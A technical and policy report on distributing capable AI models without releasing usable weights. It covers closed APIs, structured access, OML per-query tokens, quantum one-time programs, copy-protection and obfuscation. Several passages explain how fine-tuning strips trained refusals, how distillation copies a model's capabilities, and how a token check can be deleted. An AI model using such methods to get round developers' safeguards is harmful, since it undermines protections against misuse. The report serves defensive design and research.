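# Prospects for distributing capable AI models without releasing usable weights

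## Closed APIs, open weights and the space between them

Companies that train large AI models distribute them in two main ways. Some, such as Anthropic with Claude, keep the model on servers they control and let customers send it requests over the internet through a closed API (application programming interface). Others, such as DeepSeek with R1, publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. A third arrangement, which could be called protected local deployment, would put a capable model on a machine in the customer's possession without letting the customer read or change the weights. Its prospects depend on what a person gains by holding a model's weights, and on how much of that a developer can withhold while still supplying a model that runs.

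### What the holder of a model file can do

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. A program called the tokenizer splits the input into tokens and assigns each one a number. The model converts each of these into a long list of numbers, transforms the lists layer by layer through multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a model in this way, as opposed to training it, is called inference. The weights are the numbers the model multiplies by, and training adjusts them to improve its predictions. The architecture specifies where each weight is used in the calculation. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) accordingly counts a model as open-weight only if its developer supplies the complete weights,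 the tokenizer, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to compute next-token probabilities for any input.

The resulting files are large but easy to move. Mistral's Devstral 2, one of the models that the software-tools company GitLab (2026) supports for customers who host their own AI, has 123 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, it takes up about 246 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors, but anyone who copies the file avoids that cost.

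Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model as often as they like without being monitored, and can give copies away. They can also examine the model's parameters. Some research into how models work and how to make them safe requires this access, which an API alone does not provide (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a general model to medical note-taking, or to a language with little written material. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon, but those refusals are stored in the weights, so fine-tuning can remove them. Developers often add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, but these are separate programs, so the holder of the file can leave them switched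 off.

Developers have tried to make refusals hard to remove, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to undo the tamper-resistant training methods then available. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better. The institute, working with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found this over ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, without significantly reducing performance. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that filtering may weaken beneficial capabilities too. Fine-tuning can also erode safeguards by accident, as it did in research cited by Tse and colleagues that used harmless, commonly used datasets.

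The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect this kind of misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Size gives only limited protection, though, because one such actor can publish the stripped version for everyone else.

A developer cannot recall open weights after releasing them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy still has it. Licence terms do not solve this problem. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but reports alleged that such use had happened anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, took this as a sign that legal protections offer little practical security after release.

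### What a closed API keeps in the developer's hands

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor usage, cap the number of requests, detect anomalous activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off a customer and withdraw the model altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that none of them works on a downloaded copy. Fixes to a hosted model reach all users at once, but users of an open-weight model get them only if they choose to install them.

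Closed access comes in degrees. The most restricted form gives customers only a chat window. Less restricted forms let customers' own software send requests, and some developers also let customers fine-tune through the API; Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. The training runs on servers the developer controls, and the customer never holds the altered weights.

These controls have limits. A developer sees customers' requests but often learns little about what they do with the answers. A rival can also train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation, which copies much of a model's behaviour without access to its weights. Caps on requests make distillation slower and more expensive. Someone might also steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres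 may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The closed API is therefore an imperfect benchmark, and a developer that ships its weights to other people's buildings starts from a weaker position.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares closed APIs and open weights from a business customer's perspective. With an API, the provider runs updates and controls. Open weights let a business keep data in-house, customise the model and decide when to change versions, but the business has to handle deployment and maintenance.

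### Who wants something in between

Privacy drives much of the demand. Every request to a closed API sends the customer's text to somebody else's computer, which is a concern when it contains a patient's record or a client's accounts. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) cites restrictions at JPMorgan, Citi and Goldman Sachs, and warnings in health care about HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. Its sources for these date from 2023, so they are better evidence of how the concern began than of what those banks do now.

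Hospitals also have steady, predictable workloads, which suit having their own server. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) gives the example of a mid-sized hospital whose server handles 15 requests a second for 12 hours a day, or about 648,000 requests daily, for jobs such as triage and writing up records. It also cites a figure from the market research firm IDC showing that equipment on customers' own premises accounted for 15.9% of worldwide spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025. That figure covers AI infrastructure in general and doesn't measure how many of the buyers would have preferred a closed model.

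Better evidence on that point came in December 2026, when Amazon's cloud division, AWS, began offering Anthropic's Claude on equipment that AWS installs and runs inside customers' data centres. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) describes the intended customers as public bodies, heavily regulated industries and organisations in countries with strict data sovereignty laws. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) explains the interest of three of them. Akbank, a Turkish bank, works under national rules that keep systems and data in the country. Forlex, a Brazilian legal technology company, serves law firms with strict duties of confidentiality. Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, is still weighing technical feasibility and cost alongside its digital sovereignty requirements. It is unclear how far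 any of them has got. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reported that Akbank was already using the service, while Amazon says only that the bank is looking to use it.

That service would not suit everyone who wants a local model. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) notes that the equipment stays linked to an AWS region for management. Some government and industrial networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no outside connection. GitLab calls open models on local hardware the only viable path for these networks. Vehicles and other devices that lose their signal have a similar problem.

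Most of these customers could download an open-weight model, and many do, but they lose capability. GitLab, which sells to such customers and has an interest in saying so, describes regulated and isolated sites as a step behind. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by less than a year. Demand for protected local deployment therefore rises and falls with that gap. If open-weight models caught up, a hospital would have much less reason to accept a model it cannot inspect.

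Developers have their own reasons, which would remain even if the gap closed. They would like to sell to these customers without giving away the product. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) lists theft of weights from third-party infrastructure and exposure of customers' data as separate threats, and suggests trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that the machine's owner cannot look into, as a remedy for both. *On-Premises LLM Deployment Demands a Middle Path* argues that running closed models on customers' own infrastructure would protect private data and reduce misuse, provided that the design prevents theft and still lets customers adapt the model.

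Running a model locally keeps prompts away from a cloud provider but does not by itself keep them secret. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined four families of open-weight models on two consumer platforms and found that confidentiality also depended on how long the software keeps data, what it writes to disk and how well it isolates its clients from one another.

### Structured access

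The theory behind the middle ground is older than most of this demand. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a trained model as both information and a tool. The model is a file that people can inspect, copy and share, but on the right computer it can also finish an essay or sort social media posts by political category. Shevlane argues that a developer who thinks of the model only as information can't find the right amount to publish, because users will have either too little information to run the model or enough to do anything with it.

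Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its researchers worried that it often produced offensive replies, so they published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could run the whole chatbot. Withholding the code perhaps screened out less determined users, but determination is a poor sign of good intentions. Shevlane adds that developers cannot take back published information or stop recipients from passing it on.

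Structured access means letting people use an AI system without giving them the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. It requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, through either the software itself or procedures around it. For example, a developer that wanted to keep its model out of medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet customers and turn away those who planned to diagnose people. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building their own version. An open-weight release has no modification or reproduction controls, so users can remove its use controls.

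Shevlane compares distributing AI models to distributing machines that print DNA. A laboratory that prints DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences. As more buyers get their own machines, that screening covers less of the DNA being printed, and some biologists have called for locks in the hardware, which correspond to protected local deployment of AI models.

He thought the screening laboratory, which for AI means the cloud, was a much better model. He called applying structured access to software on the user's own computer "an uphill struggle". A developer could still choose its recipients or issue licence keys that expire, but it could not monitor how people used the software. To protect the model itself, he listed methods published between 2018 and 2021. Developers could distil it into a smaller network that hides the original's structure and is harder to fine-tune, add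 weights that ruin its performance if altered, or train it to work well only with a secret key. He also mentioned sealing the software inside hardware that is hard to access, as car makers can with autonomous vehicles. Developers may have no choice but to run the software in the vehicle, since a car cannot rely on a strong connection.

That struggle has two parts: hiding the weights from the owner of the machine that runs them, and monitoring how people use the model. The first is a technical problem of secrecy, which later work has tried to solve with secure chips and with proposals such as OML, a scheme for models that people can download but can use only with the developer's authorisation. Monitoring requires the machine to report back, which an air-gapped customer has ruled out.

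Shevlane also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that publishing a model lets users do what they like with it but gives them no say over what others do. The objection is stronger for local deployment, where the developer's control extends to a machine on someone else's premises.

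### Six requirements

Together, the developers' worries and the customers' needs lead to six requirements for protected local deployment. A closed API meets all but the first, although theft remains a risk, while an open-weight release meets only the first.

1. **The model runs locally at useful speed.** Prompts and answers stay on the recipient's premises or device, and the answers come quickly enough to be worth having. For a hospital service that writes up records, *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* sets a target of one second to the first token and, with small models, a twentieth of a second for each token after that.
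2. **The recipient cannot read the weights,** whether from the disk, from memory or from the wiring between chips. Distillation does not count as reading, because it produces a different model, and it needs defences of its own.
3. **The recipient cannot pass on a working copy.** This does not follow from the second requirement. People can copy a file they cannot read, and if the copy runs anywhere, the developer no longer decides who uses the model.
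4. **The recipient cannot remove the safeguards,** which covers both the refusals in the weights and the filters around them. Jailbreaks, prompts that coax a model past its refusals, fall outside this requirement, since they leave the safeguards in place and trouble closed APIs as well.
5. **The recipient cannot fine-tune the model without permission.** Many customers will want that permission, so a scheme that blocks all fine-tuning meets the requirement at a price.
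6. **The developer can end access.** On a connected machine it can revoke a key. On an air-gapped one the means of ending access has to travel with the model, most simply as a licence that expires, and the developer must choose the date before it knows of any reason to stop.

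## What a perfectly unreadable model would and would not prevent

Most technical work on protected local deployment tries to stop recipients from reading the weights. Suppose it succeeded completely, and a developer could publish an ordinary file that runs on an ordinary computer and answers prompts as the original model would. However long people studied the file, they would learn nothing that they could not have learned by sending it prompts.

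Nobody can make a perfectly unreadable file of a large model today, and cryptographers have proved that this is impossible for some programs, as *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes. Imagining one is still useful because it separates the problem of hiding a model from the problem of controlling what people do with it.

### The sealed file and the six requirements

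Four of the six requirements hold. The file runs locally and hides its weights by assumption. Direct fine-tuning fails because the recipient can neither calculate how each weight should change nor change it. People can still put standing instructions in front of every prompt or write software that edits the answers, but these leave the model and its trained refusals unchanged. Filters remain only if the developer seals them into the same file, so that a prompt cannot reach the model without passing through them.

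A perfectly unreadable model would not meet the other two requirements. Every copy of the file works as well as the original, so a customer can hand the model to anyone. The developer also has no way to end access. An expiry date would not help, because the file takes the date from the computer's clock, which the recipient can set back. Nor would a limit on the number of uses, because the recipient can keep an untouched copy and switch to it when the first one runs out.

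Gunn and Movassagh (2024) describe a trade-off between usability and exclusivity in *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm*. If a company distributes obfuscated software, which is rewritten so that nobody can follow its workings, customers can run it without contacting a server, but the company cannot limit how often they do so.

The developer also can't see how people use the model. Someone looking for a jailbreak can have software write and test prompts continuously without risking a suspended account. The developer can't fix the copies people already hold either, so a jailbreak that works on one copy will keep working on every copy of that version. This is still somewhat safer than releasing open weights, because people who have the weights can remove the refusals and don't need a jailbreak.

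### Distillation as a way around the seal

Distillation is a more serious problem. With unlimited queries, the recipient can train a second model on the sealed model's outputs, then read, fine-tune and publish the second model's weights. To the extent that the second model matches the original, the recipient has recovered what the seal was meant to withhold. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that distillation lets developers copy a leading model's capabilities without building comparably strong safeguards.

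Recent accusations against Chinese AI companies give some idea of how many answers are involved. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, a summary of the accusations, attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, mostly on coding and the use of software tools, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, aimed at Claude's reasoning.

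A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of companies accused of distilling US models. The agencies say the listed companies have taken billions of tokens in total from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They say this made the companies' own models significantly faster and cheaper to develop.

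These figures come from a competitor and the US government. They show how much the companies collected, which may be more or less than they needed. The companies were also improving models they already had. Training a model from scratch would take far more data, but nobody has to do that while good open-weight models are available.

A local copy makes collection on this scale easy. The hospital server described earlier usually handles 648,000 requests in a 12-hour day. At that rate, it would produce 150,000 answers in under three hours and 16 million in about 25 such days. A leading model working through long coding tasks would be much slower on the same equipment, but its owner could run it all night and copy it to other machines.

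Developers have some room to respond to distillation when they serve a model through a closed API. Anthropic estimates, on early evidence, that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%, though outsiders cannot easily check this. Methods that monitor accounts and traffic would be useless for a sealed file, which generates neither. A method that changes the answers themselves, for example by leaving out the model's reasoning, could be built into the file, but the developer could not revise it as distillers adapted.

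### A permission token for every query

One response is to make the file useless without the owner's continuing cooperation. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model that anyone can download but that answers a prompt properly only with a permission token for that prompt. The initials stand for open-access, monetizable and loyal, where "loyal" means the model enforces the owner's policies before it answers. The proposal began as a white paper for Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with cryptocurrency technology, and the authors revised it in 2025.

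Their definition starts with an original model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x). A conversion process produces a protected version, M_oml, which takes both an input and a token. The correct token for x is

p_x = σ(h(x), k_own)

Here h turns the prompt into a short code, k_own is a secret key that only the owner holds, and σ combines the two into a token, much as a digital signature does. A token for one prompt is therefore no good for another. An ideal scheme keeps four promises:

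1. Authorisation: the user sends h(x) to the owner, who returns p_x if they approve the request.
2. Fidelity: with the correct token, the protected model answers almost as well as the original. If d measures the distance between two answers, then d(M_oml(x, p_x), M(x)) ≤ ε_utility, where ε_utility is a small permitted loss.
3. Protection: with an invalid token p, the answer is worse by a larger margin, so d(M_oml(x, p), M(x)) > ε_robust, where ε_robust is greater than ε_utility.
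4. Overhead: an authorised query costs at most 1 + ε_overhead times as much computation as the same query to the original.

Requiring tokens to query the model solves most of the problems with the sealed file. People can still copy the file, but anyone who receives a copy has to ask the owner for tokens, and the owner can refuse. The owner can also limit the number of queries, charge for each one, and end a customer's access by issuing no more tokens.

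The user has to contact the owner for every prompt, so the model can't run at air-gapped sites or in a vehicle that has lost its signal. Cheng and colleagues write that models become independent of their creators once distributed, which is hard to reconcile with needing the creator's permission for each answer. Cheng's (2025) slides on the paper, *OML*, suggest that a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) or a group of parties could issue tokens in the owner's place. That would protect customers if the owner went bankrupt or changed the terms, but they would still need a connection.

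Privacy also conflicts with screening. The owner receives h(x), and if h is a cryptographic commitment, a code that reveals nothing about its contents, the prompt stays private, but the owner cannot tell a discharge summary from a request for help with a weapon. They can still count queries and refuse particular customers, but any filtering by content has to happen inside the file. An owner who wants to screen prompts needs an h that reveals something about them, and a hospital that chose local deployment to keep its records private might not accept that.

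### Why a simple check fails

The obvious way to build such a model is to put a token check in front of M, but this fails because the user has the whole program. The program verifies the token, runs M if the token is valid and returns nothing if it is not. The user can find the line that performs the check, delete it and run M without tokens, even if the signature scheme is unbreakable.

Cheng and colleagues define two security requirements that a real scheme would have to meet, each as a game. In both games, the attacker receives the protected model, can inspect every parameter and every step of its computation, and can obtain authorised answers to N queries of their choice.

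In the extraction game, the attacker then produces a stand-alone model M′ that needs no tokens. A referee draws a fresh input that the attacker has not queried, and the attacker wins if the answer from M′ is within ε_utility of the original's. A scheme resists extraction if every attacker with running time t and N queries wins with at most a small, stated probability. In the forgery game, the attacker keeps the protected model but has to forge a token for the fresh input, and wins if the protected model's answer with that token is within ε_utility of the original's. A scheme needs to pass both tests, since an unforgeable token is useless if attackers can remove the part of the program that checks for it.

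The simple check passes the forgery test but fails the extraction test. The paper concludes that a designer has to build the check into the model's calculations so that removing it ruins the model. Cheng's example uses a common neural network operation that replaces any negative number with zero. A failed check would change that zero to a one and spoil every later calculation. An attacker who worked this out could fix the value at zero, so the trick slows attackers down but doesn't stop them.

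The thought experiment's sealed file would solve this problem. Nobody could find the check in a program they couldn't read, so the simple version would be enough. The paper's second theorem is a similar result based on indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker form of program hiding. Perfect hiding would complement per-query tokens by protecting the check, which gives the owner control that hiding alone does not provide.

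### How many answers are enough to copy a model

Even this combination has a limit, because an attacker can use authorised answers to distil the model. Cheng and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that no OML scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the attacker can query every one and store the answers in a table that replaces the model. If it is infinite, they can fit a model to the answers from a random sample of inputs, and its average error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

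The table is not a practical threat, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than anyone could ask. The theorem rules out an absolute guarantee but does not establish how hard copying is for a real attacker.

Theorem 3 puts a number on it. Suppose the attacker knows a family of models that includes the original, collects N authorised answers to randomly drawn inputs and picks the member of the family that fits them best. The theorem then says that

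N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

answers are enough to bring the copy's average squared error down to ε or less, with probability at least 1 − δ. C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Here d no longer means distance. It is the pseudo-dimension of the family, a measure of how flexible its members are: roughly, the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of high and low outputs. A more flexible family takes more data to pin down.

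The paper gives no value of d for a real language model, so this example assumes that d is one billion, C is 1, and the outputs run from 0 to 1. An attacker who wants a 99% chance of achieving an average squared error of 0.01, or a typical miss of about 0.1, has ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. The logarithm comes to 4.6, negligible beside a billion, so N is about 1,000,000,000 / 0.0001, or ten trillion answers. The hospital's server would need about 42,000 years to produce them.

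The theorem gives a number of answers that is enough for learning, but it doesn't show that fewer would fail. Cheng and colleagues conclude that an owner must keep the number of authorised answers below a threshold of the same form. They are right that this method of copying succeeds above the threshold, but an owner who stays below it has no proof of safety. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported are less than a five-hundred-thousandth of the figure in the worked case, yet three companies apparently thought them worth running thousands of fraudulent accounts to get.

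Several things could account for the gap. The theorem covers the hardest case within the family, and real models may be much easier to imitate. It assumes that the attacker asks random questions, whereas distillers choose theirs. It also assumes that the attacker starts with no knowledge and wants to copy everything, whereas the companies in Anthropic's account had their own models and wanted particular skills. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the paper also cites a version of the bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², which lowers the figure in the same example to about 460 billion.

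The theorem overstates the attacker's ability in one respect, because it counts answers but ignores the computation needed to find the best-fitting model, which could be prohibitive for a large network. It is therefore an unreliable guide to whether an attack would succeed or fail.

An owner could still set a cap based on experience, say a few million answers. If the cap applied to each account, customers could get around it by acting together. The campaigns Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account, fewer than the hospital's server handles in a minute. If the cap applied to all customers combined, it would soon cut off legitimate ones, because the hospital alone would use 16 million answers in 25 days. The number of queries is therefore a poor way to tell a distiller from a busy customer. The content of the queries would be a better way, but a private h conceals it.

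### Why ordinary files can be copied

Permission tokens make copies of the file useless to anyone the owner refuses, but they do not stop people from copying it. Preventing copying would be more attractive, because the customer could then run the model offline while the developer still knew how many working copies existed.

An ordinary computer cannot run a model without being able to copy it. It runs a program by reading it, and it can write whatever it reads to another disk. The copy is identical, so any computer will treat it exactly as it treats the original. Encryption does not prevent this, because the recipient needs the key to run the program, and the key can be copied too. Having the program check the machine's serial number does not prevent it either, because another computer can report the same number. Such a check works only if the machine contains a secret that its owner cannot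 extract, and hardware must protect that secret.

Making a model perfectly unreadable would not prevent copying, because the recipient can duplicate a file without learning anything about it. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (Behera, Cakan and Goyal, 2026) describes copy-protection as an inherently quantum notion. Under quantum mechanics, no general procedure can duplicate an unknown state, and measuring such a state usually disturbs it. Cryptographers have tried to use these two facts to make programs that wear out with use or that people cannot duplicate.

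### One-time programs

A one-time program runs on a single input of the user's choice and then becomes useless. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced the idea in 2008. A non-quantum version needs special hardware, because otherwise the user can copy the program before running it. If a quantum version worked for AI models, a developer could sell a customer a thousand one-time tokens to use offline, and access would end when the tokens ran out. OML cannot do this, because the owner has to see a code for each prompt before issuing that prompt's token.

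Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila showed in 2013 that, even with quantum states, one-time versions of deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, are impossible without special hardware. Because the input determines the answer, a user with a quantum computer can run the program and read the answer while leaving the quantum state essentially undisturbed. The user can then run the computation backwards to recover the token and use it on another input.

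Language models usually choose each token of their answer partly at random, which can avoid this problem. Gunn and Movassagh built a general scheme for randomised programs, including generative AI. The owner picks a secret set of bit strings and prepares a quantum state that combines all of them. To authorise an input bit of 0, the user measures the state in a way that yields a random string from the secret set. To authorise a 1, the user makes a different measurement, which yields a string from a related set. Either measurement destroys the state, so the user can authorise only one of the two values. A longer prompt needs several such states.

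The user then gives the prompt and its signature to an ordinary obfuscated program that contains the model. The program runs the model only if the signature is valid, and it derives the model's random choices from both the prompt and the signature. Once the user has read a sufficiently unpredictable answer, they are therefore committed to the prompt and signature that produced it and cannot rewind to try another.

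The quantum requirements are modest. The token's size and complexity do not depend on the model, and in one version the user only has to store small quantum states and measure them. Gunn and Movassagh think a demonstration on a small, noisy quantum device is plausible. The ordinary program is harder to build because it has to hide an entire model. Their proof treats the obfuscator as a perfect black box, so the scheme adds one-time use to the sealed file but does not show how to build that file.

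The proof also requires that every prompt have a wide range of likely answers. This excludes models that always pick the most probable next token and questions with yes-or-no answers. Long answers can also be vulnerable. Gupte and colleagues explain that if some feature of the output is the same every time, an attacker can extract that feature for many inputs from a single token. Their example is a program whose possible outputs for a given input are either all even or all odd. In many uses, the fixed part of the answer is the part the customer wants. For example, a chatbot might word a diagnosis in a thousand ways but name the same disease in each, which would leave the name open to this kind of attack.

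Researchers are still working out what one-time programs can guarantee. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) notes that the strictest guarantee, under which the user gets one answer and nothing more, is impossible unless a single query is essentially enough to learn the program. The paper proposes several weaker definitions for randomised programs. Gupte and colleagues proved that no single method can leak as little as possible for every program, if certain problems are hard for quantum computers. They found positive results for a restricted class of programs, but those results again assume perfect black boxes.

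### Quantum copy-protection

People can run a copy-protected program as often as they like but cannot duplicate it. Scott Aaronson proposed the idea in 2009. The developer encodes the program in a quantum state, and the security goal is that nobody can split this state into two that both still work. Under the definition in *More is Less* (2026), someone with k protected copies must be unable to produce k + 1 programs that work well enough.

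Quantum copy-protection would meet the missing requirement for AI models, that the recipient cannot pass on a working copy. A customer could give the quantum state away but could not keep a copy. The customer could also use it offline, without asking for tokens. Because queries would remain unlimited and private, copy-protection would not help prevent jailbreaks. The developer could end access only by getting the state back.

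A perfectly unreadable model would not stop distillation either. The definition allows for this by covering only functions that nobody can learn by querying them. Anyone who can work out a function from its answers can write an ordinary program that does the same thing, and that program is easy to copy. Whether a language model counts as unlearnable depends on how good an imitation has to be. As far as is publicly known, sixteen million exchanges have not given anyone an exact replica of Claude, but a customer may be satisfied with much less.

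In proofs that assume perfect black boxes, copy-protection is possible for every unlearnable program, according to Gunn and Movassagh. Without that assumption, researchers have found unlearnable programs that no scheme can protect. *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (Çakan and Goyal, 2025) gives a method for protecting a broad class of cryptographic schemes, assuming a strong form of indistinguishability obfuscation. The method requires a version of the program that answers most inputs normally but gives no help with those related to a chosen one. Cryptographers design functions with this property, but there is no reason to expect a language model to have it, because its answers to related questions draw on the same weights.

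Behera and colleagues called the state of the field "quite unsatisfactory" in August 2026. For decryption keys, among the most studied cases, they counted eight competing definitions of security, and nobody had shown that any one of them implied all the others. They proposed a stronger definition and used it to protect point functions, which are programs that accept one secret input and reject everything else, as a password checker does. Aaronson had singled out point functions in 2009 as a natural place to start, but until this result nobody had protected them under the most natural definition without idealised assumptions.

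## What program obfuscation can promise and what it costs

The sealed file in the thought experiment is a perfectly obfuscated program. Software companies have long sold weaker obfuscation tools, which rename variables, scramble the order of instructions and add code that does nothing. Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team of reverse engineers to defeat such protection eventually. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, likens it to a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed distance along the alphabet (Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*). Cryptographers want a method they can prove secure, so they first have to define what it should hide.

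### Virtual black-box obfuscation

The strictest definition is virtual black-box obfuscation. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) that gives the same answers and is not vastly larger or slower. It is a virtual black box if holding O(P) is no more useful than sending inputs to P on somebody else's server. Formally, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S, which can only query P, such that

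|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| is negligible.

An adversary A studies the obfuscated code of a program P and answers a yes-or-no question about P. A simulator S, which can only query P, must be able to answer the same question almost as well. For a language model with a filter sealed inside, this would mean that the customer gets filtered answers and learns nothing else.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can guarantee, for every program, that a copy reveals no more than queries would. Their proof uses a program with two modes and two long random passwords, a and b. In the first mode, the program takes a string and returns b if the string is a, and zero otherwise. In the second, it takes another program, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b, and zero otherwise. Someone who can only send queries will see only zeros, because getting any other answer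 requires guessing a password. They cannot distinguish the program from a dummy that always returns zero. Someone who holds an obfuscated copy can feed it to its own second mode. The copy still turns a into b, so the answer is 1, whereas the dummy would return zero. The holder can therefore tell the two programs apart, and the obfuscator cannot prevent this without changing the program's answers.

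A program with a fixed input length may be too long to take its own code as input. Barak and colleagues handled that case with a form of encryption that lets someone who has a copy of the program run it one step at a time on encrypted data.

The theorem rules out a method that can hide every program, but a particular program may still be possible to hide. A program that just doubles its input is trivially easy, because anyone can reconstruct it from a few answers and learn nothing more from its code. The counterexample does not apply directly to a particular language model, which has no planted passwords and could not read a 246-gigabyte copy of itself as a prompt. But nobody has proved that a language model can be hidden in this sense. A developer who claimed to have hidden one would need an argument about that specific model, since no general theorem can supply one.

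### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same 2001 paper proposed a more modest goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, give a compact definition: for any two programs Γ₀ and Γ₁ that compute the same function,

Obf(Γ₀) ≈ Obf(Γ₁),

where ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two apart. The programs must also be the same size, since otherwise the length of the file could give the game away. The obfuscated program may be larger than the original, but only by a polynomial in the original's size and in a security parameter λ. Breaking the scheme should take about 2^λ steps, and Buterin gives 100 or 120 as standard values for λ.

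Suppose one program computes (a + b) × c and another computes a × c + b × c. They always give the same output, so once they are padded to the same length and obfuscated, nobody can tell which is which. The self-feeding trick does not break this guarantee, because both programs in any such pair would respond to it in the same way.

iO hides which of several equivalent programs the developer started from, but it does not guarantee that any particular secret inside the program stays hidden. Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum proposed a more useful way to interpret this guarantee in 2007, called best-possible obfuscation, under which the obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of the same size that computes the same function. Efficient iO achieves this. To see why, let Q be the least revealing program of that size that computes the same function as P. Obf(P) and Obf(Q) look alike,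 so anything an attacker can learn from the first they can also learn from the second. Anyone who has Q can obfuscate it themselves, so Obf(Q) reveals nothing that Q did not.

For a model M with a built-in filter, the protection depends on what Q might be. Suppose a second model, M′, matches M exactly on every prompt the filter allows but has no knowledge of weapons. With the filter in front, M and M′ compute the same function. If an M′ of the same size exists, even if nobody has built it, iO hides which of the two is in the file, so no efficient attacker can extract the weapons knowledge.

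But M′ has to match the model exactly on every permitted prompt, which is difficult because the weights that help a model with chemistry homework also help it with nerve agents. Nobody has shown that an M′ exists for any real model, and without one, iO gives no assurance that the filter will stay in place. The guarantee of being "no more revealing than Q" would also do little to protect the weights if every program of the right size that behaves like the model is itself a network that people can read and fine-tune.

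Real schemes may hide more than this. In 2023 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin, Ji Luo and Daniel Wichs constructed ideal obfuscation in a model that idealises a hash function, a standard tool for scrambling data. A developer could replace the idealised function with a real one and hope the scheme stays secure. Barak's theorem means that the resulting scheme cannot be secure for every program, although it might be for the ones people care about.

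### Does iO make OML secure?

Cheng and colleagues rely on iO for their second theorem, which concerns OML, their scheme for a downloadable model that needs a token for every prompt. They claim that if iO exists for the relevant class of models and nobody can forge the owner's signatures, some OML scheme resists both extraction and forgery. The owner publishes iO(C), where C is the simple check from earlier, except that it returns noise instead of nothing when the token is invalid.

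The forgery half of the proof works. If an attacker gets a good answer to a fresh prompt, the check must have accepted their token, so they have forged a signature. This argument relies on only one property of obfuscation, that it leaves the program's answers unchanged.

The extraction half has a gap. The proof compares C with C₁, a program that computes the same function but whose check is too entangled with the model for anyone to separate. Because iO makes the obfuscated versions look alike, an attack that strips the check from one would also strip it from the other. The proof treats this as a contradiction, but it is one only if C₁ resists the attack, which the proof assumes. An attack that works on every program computing the function would be consistent with iO.

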